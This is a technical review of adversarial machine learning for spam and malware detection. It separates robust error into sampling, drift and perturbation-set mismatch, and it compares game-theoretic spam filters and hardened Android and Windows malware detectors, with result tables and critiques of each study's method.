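Image benchmarks draw their training and test images from one collection, and the test attacker usually has the same perturbation set U(x) that the learner trained against. Spam filters and malware detectors must classify messages and files that people wrote after training ended, and vendors know only some of the ways people can disguise them. The assumptions that the training and test data share one distribution and that U(x) is known therefore both fail.

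### Drift and mismatch

Let D be the data distribution during the training period and D′ the later one. Let U be the perturbation set that the vendor assumed and U′ the one that evaders really have. Write R(ĥ; D, U) for the robust risk of the trained classifier ĥ under a given pair. Its robust risk in the field exceeds its training robust risk by the sum of three terms:

- **sampling:** R(ĥ; D, U) − R̂(ĥ), which is the robust generalization gap
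- **drift:** R(ĥ; D′, U) − R(ĥ; D, U)
- **mismatch:** R(ĥ; D′, U′) − R(ĥ; D′, U)

Suppose a detector's robust error is 2% on its training files, 7% on new files from the same months, 20% on next year's files, and 45% once evaders use changes the vendor didn't model. Sampling error accounts for 5 points of the increase, drift for 13, and the mismatch between modeled and actual changes for 25. Training on more files from the same months would reduce only the sampling error. If a test reports only the 45%, the vendor can't tell which of the three to fix.

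Drift and mismatch can't be cleanly separated, because disguised old malware can be hard to tell from new malware. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on detecting new malware campaigns, adds that nobody can predict whether future variants will be disguised old malware or new malware. Some drift is also evasion, because malware authors change their programs partly to avoid detection.

### Spam filtering as a game with costs

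Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, modelled spam filtering as a game in which the opponent pays for changes instead of choosing freely from a set. The opponent stands for everyone who sends email, including legitimate senders. The filter gives an email x the score w·x and flags it as spam if the score is positive. If the senders turn each training email xᵢ into zᵢ, the two sides pay:

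- **filter:** average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ))) + (ρ_F/2)·‖w‖²
- **senders:** average of log(1 + exp(w·zᵢ)) + (ρ_S/2)·(average of ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²)

The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The senders' loss rises with the spam score for both labels, so a wrongly blocked newsletter hurts both sides and the game is not zero-sum. The penalty ρ_S serves the same purpose as a perturbation set, since a higher penalty leads to smaller changes.

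Both sides move at the same time. If the filter plays its strategy from one Nash equilibrium and the senders play theirs from another, both can do arbitrarily badly, so Brückner and colleagues looked for conditions under which only one equilibrium exists. Convex, smooth losses, strongly convex penalties and bounded, convex strategy sets guarantee at least one. To guarantee uniqueness, the two losses must also have the same curvature at every score, and the penalties must be large enough. With the cost functions above, they are large enough when ρ_F·ρ_S ≥ 1.

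In tests on 400 emails, two algorithms always reached the same equilibrium when this condition held, and they still did when the product was as low as ¼. Below ¼, some runs failed to converge or ended at different equilibria.

The proof of an earlier uniqueness theorem, from 2009, was flawed. It split a matrix into two parts, showed that all the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the whole matrix had the property it needed. This doesn't follow, because the sum of two such matrices can have a negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has −2 as an eigenvalue.

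Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, instead let the senders see the filter before they respond, so the filter no longer depends on a unique equilibrium. In the simplest version, the senders' cost rises linearly with the score, and their best response lowers the score of every email by ‖w‖²/ρ_S. A support vector machine that accounts for this shift incurs no loss only if spam scores at least 1 + ‖w‖²/ρ_S and legitimate mail scores at most −1 + ‖w‖²/ρ_S. If the filter has a freely adjustable threshold, the solution is an ordinary support vector machine that flags mail at a lower score.

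### Equilibrium filters on later mail

Both papers used the same four email collections, which each held 75,000 to 170,000 messages and covered three months to seven years. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest few thousand, and repeated this with 20 different samples. They then split the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and calculated each block's F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags).

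With four collections and 20 blocks, each pair of filters met 80 times. The table counts the statistically significant differences:

| Filter | Compared with | Wins | Losses | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash support vector machine | Ordinary support vector machine | 65 | 2 | Brückner and colleagues |
| Nash logistic regression | Ordinary logistic regression | 59 | 5 | Brückner and colleagues |
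| Worst-case word deletion | Ordinary support vector machine | 16 | 13 | Brückner and colleagues |
| Stackelberg, logistic costs | Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 | Brückner and Scheffer |
| Stackelberg, logistic costs | Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 | Brückner and Scheffer |
| Stackelberg, worst case | Nash logistic regression | 2 | 57 | Brückner and Scheffer |

Results depended little on who moved first but heavily on what the senders were assumed to want. The two worst-case filters, which treat the sender as a pure enemy, did much worse on real mail than filters that assume senders mainly want their messages delivered. The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because all 20 blocks in a collection test filters from a single training period, which makes the evidence closer to four trials than to 80.

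The equilibrium filters had little advantage on TREC 2007, the three-month collection, where Brückner and colleagues believe that training and test mail had nearly the same distribution. This would be expected if the filters' advantage came from anticipating change. On mail from an email provider, however, the advantage also shrank as the training sample grew from 50 to 3,200 messages. More old mail is little help in predicting what spammers will do next, so part of the advantage probably came from making better use of a small sample.

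A vendor must also choose ρ_S. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from the 2,000 emails that followed the training period, but it had almost no effect on performance on those emails. It did affect performance on later mail, so they could not use recent mail to decide how large a change to prepare for.

Another of their experiments comes close to a direct test of whether an equilibrium carries over. The filter computed its half of the equilibrium from one sample of 400 emails, and the simulated senders computed theirs from a separate sample from the same period. The F-measures for logistic regression were:

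| Collection | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, altered mail | Nash filter, unaltered mail | Nash filter, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better on altered mail in all four collections, so its half of the equilibrium was still useful against senders who had worked from different emails. But these senders followed their own equilibrium and did not respond to the filter they faced, so the scores may overstate its performance against a best response. The experiment also did not test the filter on altered versions of its own training mail, so the robust generalization gap is unknown.

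The tests on later mail have a similar limitation. Real spammers wrote those messages to get past the filters of the time. The spammers never faced a Nash or Stackelberg filter, and they might have adapted to one.

### When attackers depart from the assumed game

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested filters against attackers who don't follow the costs the game assumes. In their own game, the learner chooses a probability distribution over weights, and the attacker chooses one over altered versions of the training examples. An equilibrium exists if the expected costs are continuous and each player's cost is quasi-convex in that player's own strategy, meaning that the cost never rises and then falls along a straight line between two strategies.

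Heavy enough penalties would also make the equilibrium unique, but Rota Bulò and colleagues argue that requiring uniqueness may be counterproductive. A heavier penalty either restricts the learner or makes the simulated attacker weaker and potentially less realistic. In both cases, the filter may draw too loose a boundary around legitimate mail.

The spam test used training and validation samples of 1,000 messages each from the first 5,000 emails of TREC 2007, and about 2,000 test messages from the next 5,000. At the collection's average rate, 10,000 emails arrive in about 12 days, so the test involves little drift and mainly concerns mismatch. The attacker knew the filter and made the most harmful changes possible within a fixed limit. The measure was the share of attacks the filter detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate messages.

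Rota Bulò and colleagues report that their randomized classifier achieved a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers on both spam and malicious PDF files, even when the attacks differed from those in the game. Its advantage was less clear on handwritten digits, where it performed about as well as the Nash support vector machine at telling 1 from 3, and about as well as an older robust method at telling 6 from 7. They chose every classifier's settings by simulating the test attack on validation data, so all the classifiers were partly tuned to that attack.

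### Android detectors over several years

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured drift and mismatch in separate experiments. Their data set holds 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. They trained seven kinds of detector on apps from 2021 or 2022 and attacked them with malware from later years, repeating everything with ten random seeds. The simulated attackers chose from a fixed list of changes that leave an app's behaviour intact. The attack success rate is the share of malware that gets past a detector after being altered, among malware that every detector catches unaltered.

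Drift alone made undefended detectors easier to evade. An attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts evaded detection with 70.0% of malware from the training year, and with 78.7%, 89.4% and 95.4% of malware from the three following years.

To harden the detectors, McFadden and colleagues ran 15 rounds of adversarial training. In each round, an attacker with full access to the current detector searched for successful alterations, which then joined the training data. They compared an attacker that learns a general policy with one that searches greedily for each app:

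| Attacker used in training | Success of the learned policy | Success of the greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy search | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The weakness in the second row arises because the greedy attacker left many combinations of changes untried during training, much as PGD can miss harmful perturbations of an image. It is not due to a mismatch in U, since both attackers had the same list of changes.

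In a second experiment, McFadden and colleagues did create a mismatch by hardening detectors against half of the list and then gradually giving the attacker the rest. Against detectors trained with the learned policy, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had only the half used in training and 91.3% of the time when it had the full list. In the theory of unknown perturbation sets, the learner deals with this problem by continuing to update after release. McFadden and colleagues likewise conclude that adversarial training must continue as attackers gain new options.

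They then combined hardening with monthly retraining. Each month, the detector selected the 400 apps it was least certain about, received their labels and retrained. The table gives the F-measure over the test months, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the success of two attackers, one trained with full access to a detector and one that saw only verdicts:

| Training | F-measure on unaltered apps | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
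|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| The same, with new attacks added each month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly retraining on unaltered apps recovered less than half of the performance lost to drift. The hardened detectors had an average F-measure of 74.8 in the first test month but 29.5 over the whole test, and retraining raised the whole-test average to 47.9. It also raised the full-access attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. The last method runs one more round of simulated attacks on each month's new malware and adds the results to the training data. This kept nearly all of the robustness, with an F-measure less than one point below that of monthly retraining alone.

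These success rates are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve, because McFadden and colleagues trained the attackers in the original training period and did not let them adapt to the updated detectors. In the earlier experiment, where attackers could adapt to the hardened detectors, they succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% here. It is unknown how well monthly hardening would work against an attacker who also retrains every month. The paper gives the length of the test as two years in the set-up but three in the results.

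### Changes to features and changes to files

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a Windows malware detector that already adapts to drift. The detector converts each file into an image. Every month it trains on 500 files from the latest month and a fixed set of older files, whose malware dates from March to May 2024. It learns to represent the old and new files in similar ways. They tested it five times between August and December 2024, each time on the following month's malware.

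They used two kinds of attack. The feature-level attack is PGD on the image, and its result need not correspond to a working program. The file-level attack changes the program file itself and keeps it working, but sees only the detector's score. These are averages over the five months:

| Adversarial training | Feature-level attack success, radius 8/255 | File-level attack success | Unaltered malware detected |
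|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Feature-level, radius 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Feature-level, radius 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| File-level, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| File-level, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Neither kind of training reliably protected against the other kind of attack. PGD training, borrowed from image research, would have made the detector look far more robust when tested the way image classifiers are, but with little or no benefit against the attack that produces working malware.

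Attack success also depended on the size of the perturbations. Feature-level training at a radius of 2/255 held attack success to 3.2% at that radius, but success rose to 75.9% at four times the radius. Li and colleagues call this robustness overfitting. Unlike the robust overfitting of image networks, this error comes from testing on a larger set of perturbations, not from a difference between training and test files.

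Li and colleagues also tested whether robustness learned on old malware helps with new malware. It did for feature-level attacks at 2/255, where attack success was 28.6% when only the new files were perturbed in training and 3.2% when the old ones were perturbed too. For file-level attacks, altering the old malware hardly reduced attack success but cut the detection of unaltered malware by more than half. They attribute this to file-level changes being specific to each file. But the altered versions replaced the originals in the training data, so the detector also lost its examples of unaltered old malware. Training on both versions would show how much of the drop in detection came from that loss.

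The attack success rate can make such a defence look better than it is, because it covers only the malware that all nine detectors in the study catch unaltered (between 54 and 541 files per test). Robust loss also counts the malware that a detector misses without any attack. The detector trained on altered old and new malware has the lowest attack success rate, but if the file-level success rates held for everything each detector catches, it would have the highest robust error. It would miss 70% of malware, compared with 39% for the undefended detector and 34% for the one trained on altered new malware.

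### Why the generalization gap stays hidden

An image benchmark excludes drift and mismatch by design, so it could not have revealed the jump from 8.7% to 91.3% or the failure of PGD training against altered files. But the two Brückner–Scheffer spam studies scored their filters only on mail from outside the training sample, and the main results of the two malware studies give no robust accuracy on the detectors' own training files. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of a detector's robust error on later files is a generalization gap. Image studies often plot robust accuracy on both training and test data, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* does for CIFAR-10 at four attack radii.

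Computing time may be one reason for the omission. In the study by Li and colleagues, the file-level attack on the older training malware took 17.7 hours for each monthly update, even with 30 processes in parallel. PGD, by contrast, can attack a batch of images within a training step.

Sampling error and mismatch are also hard to separate when the malware collection is small. *Phantomware* points out that the number and variety of simulated attacks depend on the files available to alter. With a small collection, the learner therefore trains on fewer examples and fewer of the changes in U(x). Collecting more files from the same months could then reduce an error that looks like mismatch.

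McFadden and colleagues split each year's apps into two halves and trained each detector on one half, so their data would allow a cleaner test. An attacker with a fixed list of changes could attack a hardened detector on its own training half, then on the other half, and then on the next year's malware. The difference in the attacker's success between the two halves would measure the sampling error, and the difference between the second half and the next year's malware would measure the drift. Giving the attacker a longer list would then measure the mismatch. In each attack, the attacker would have to adapt to the detector, and the count of missed malware would have to include malware that the detector misses even without changes.
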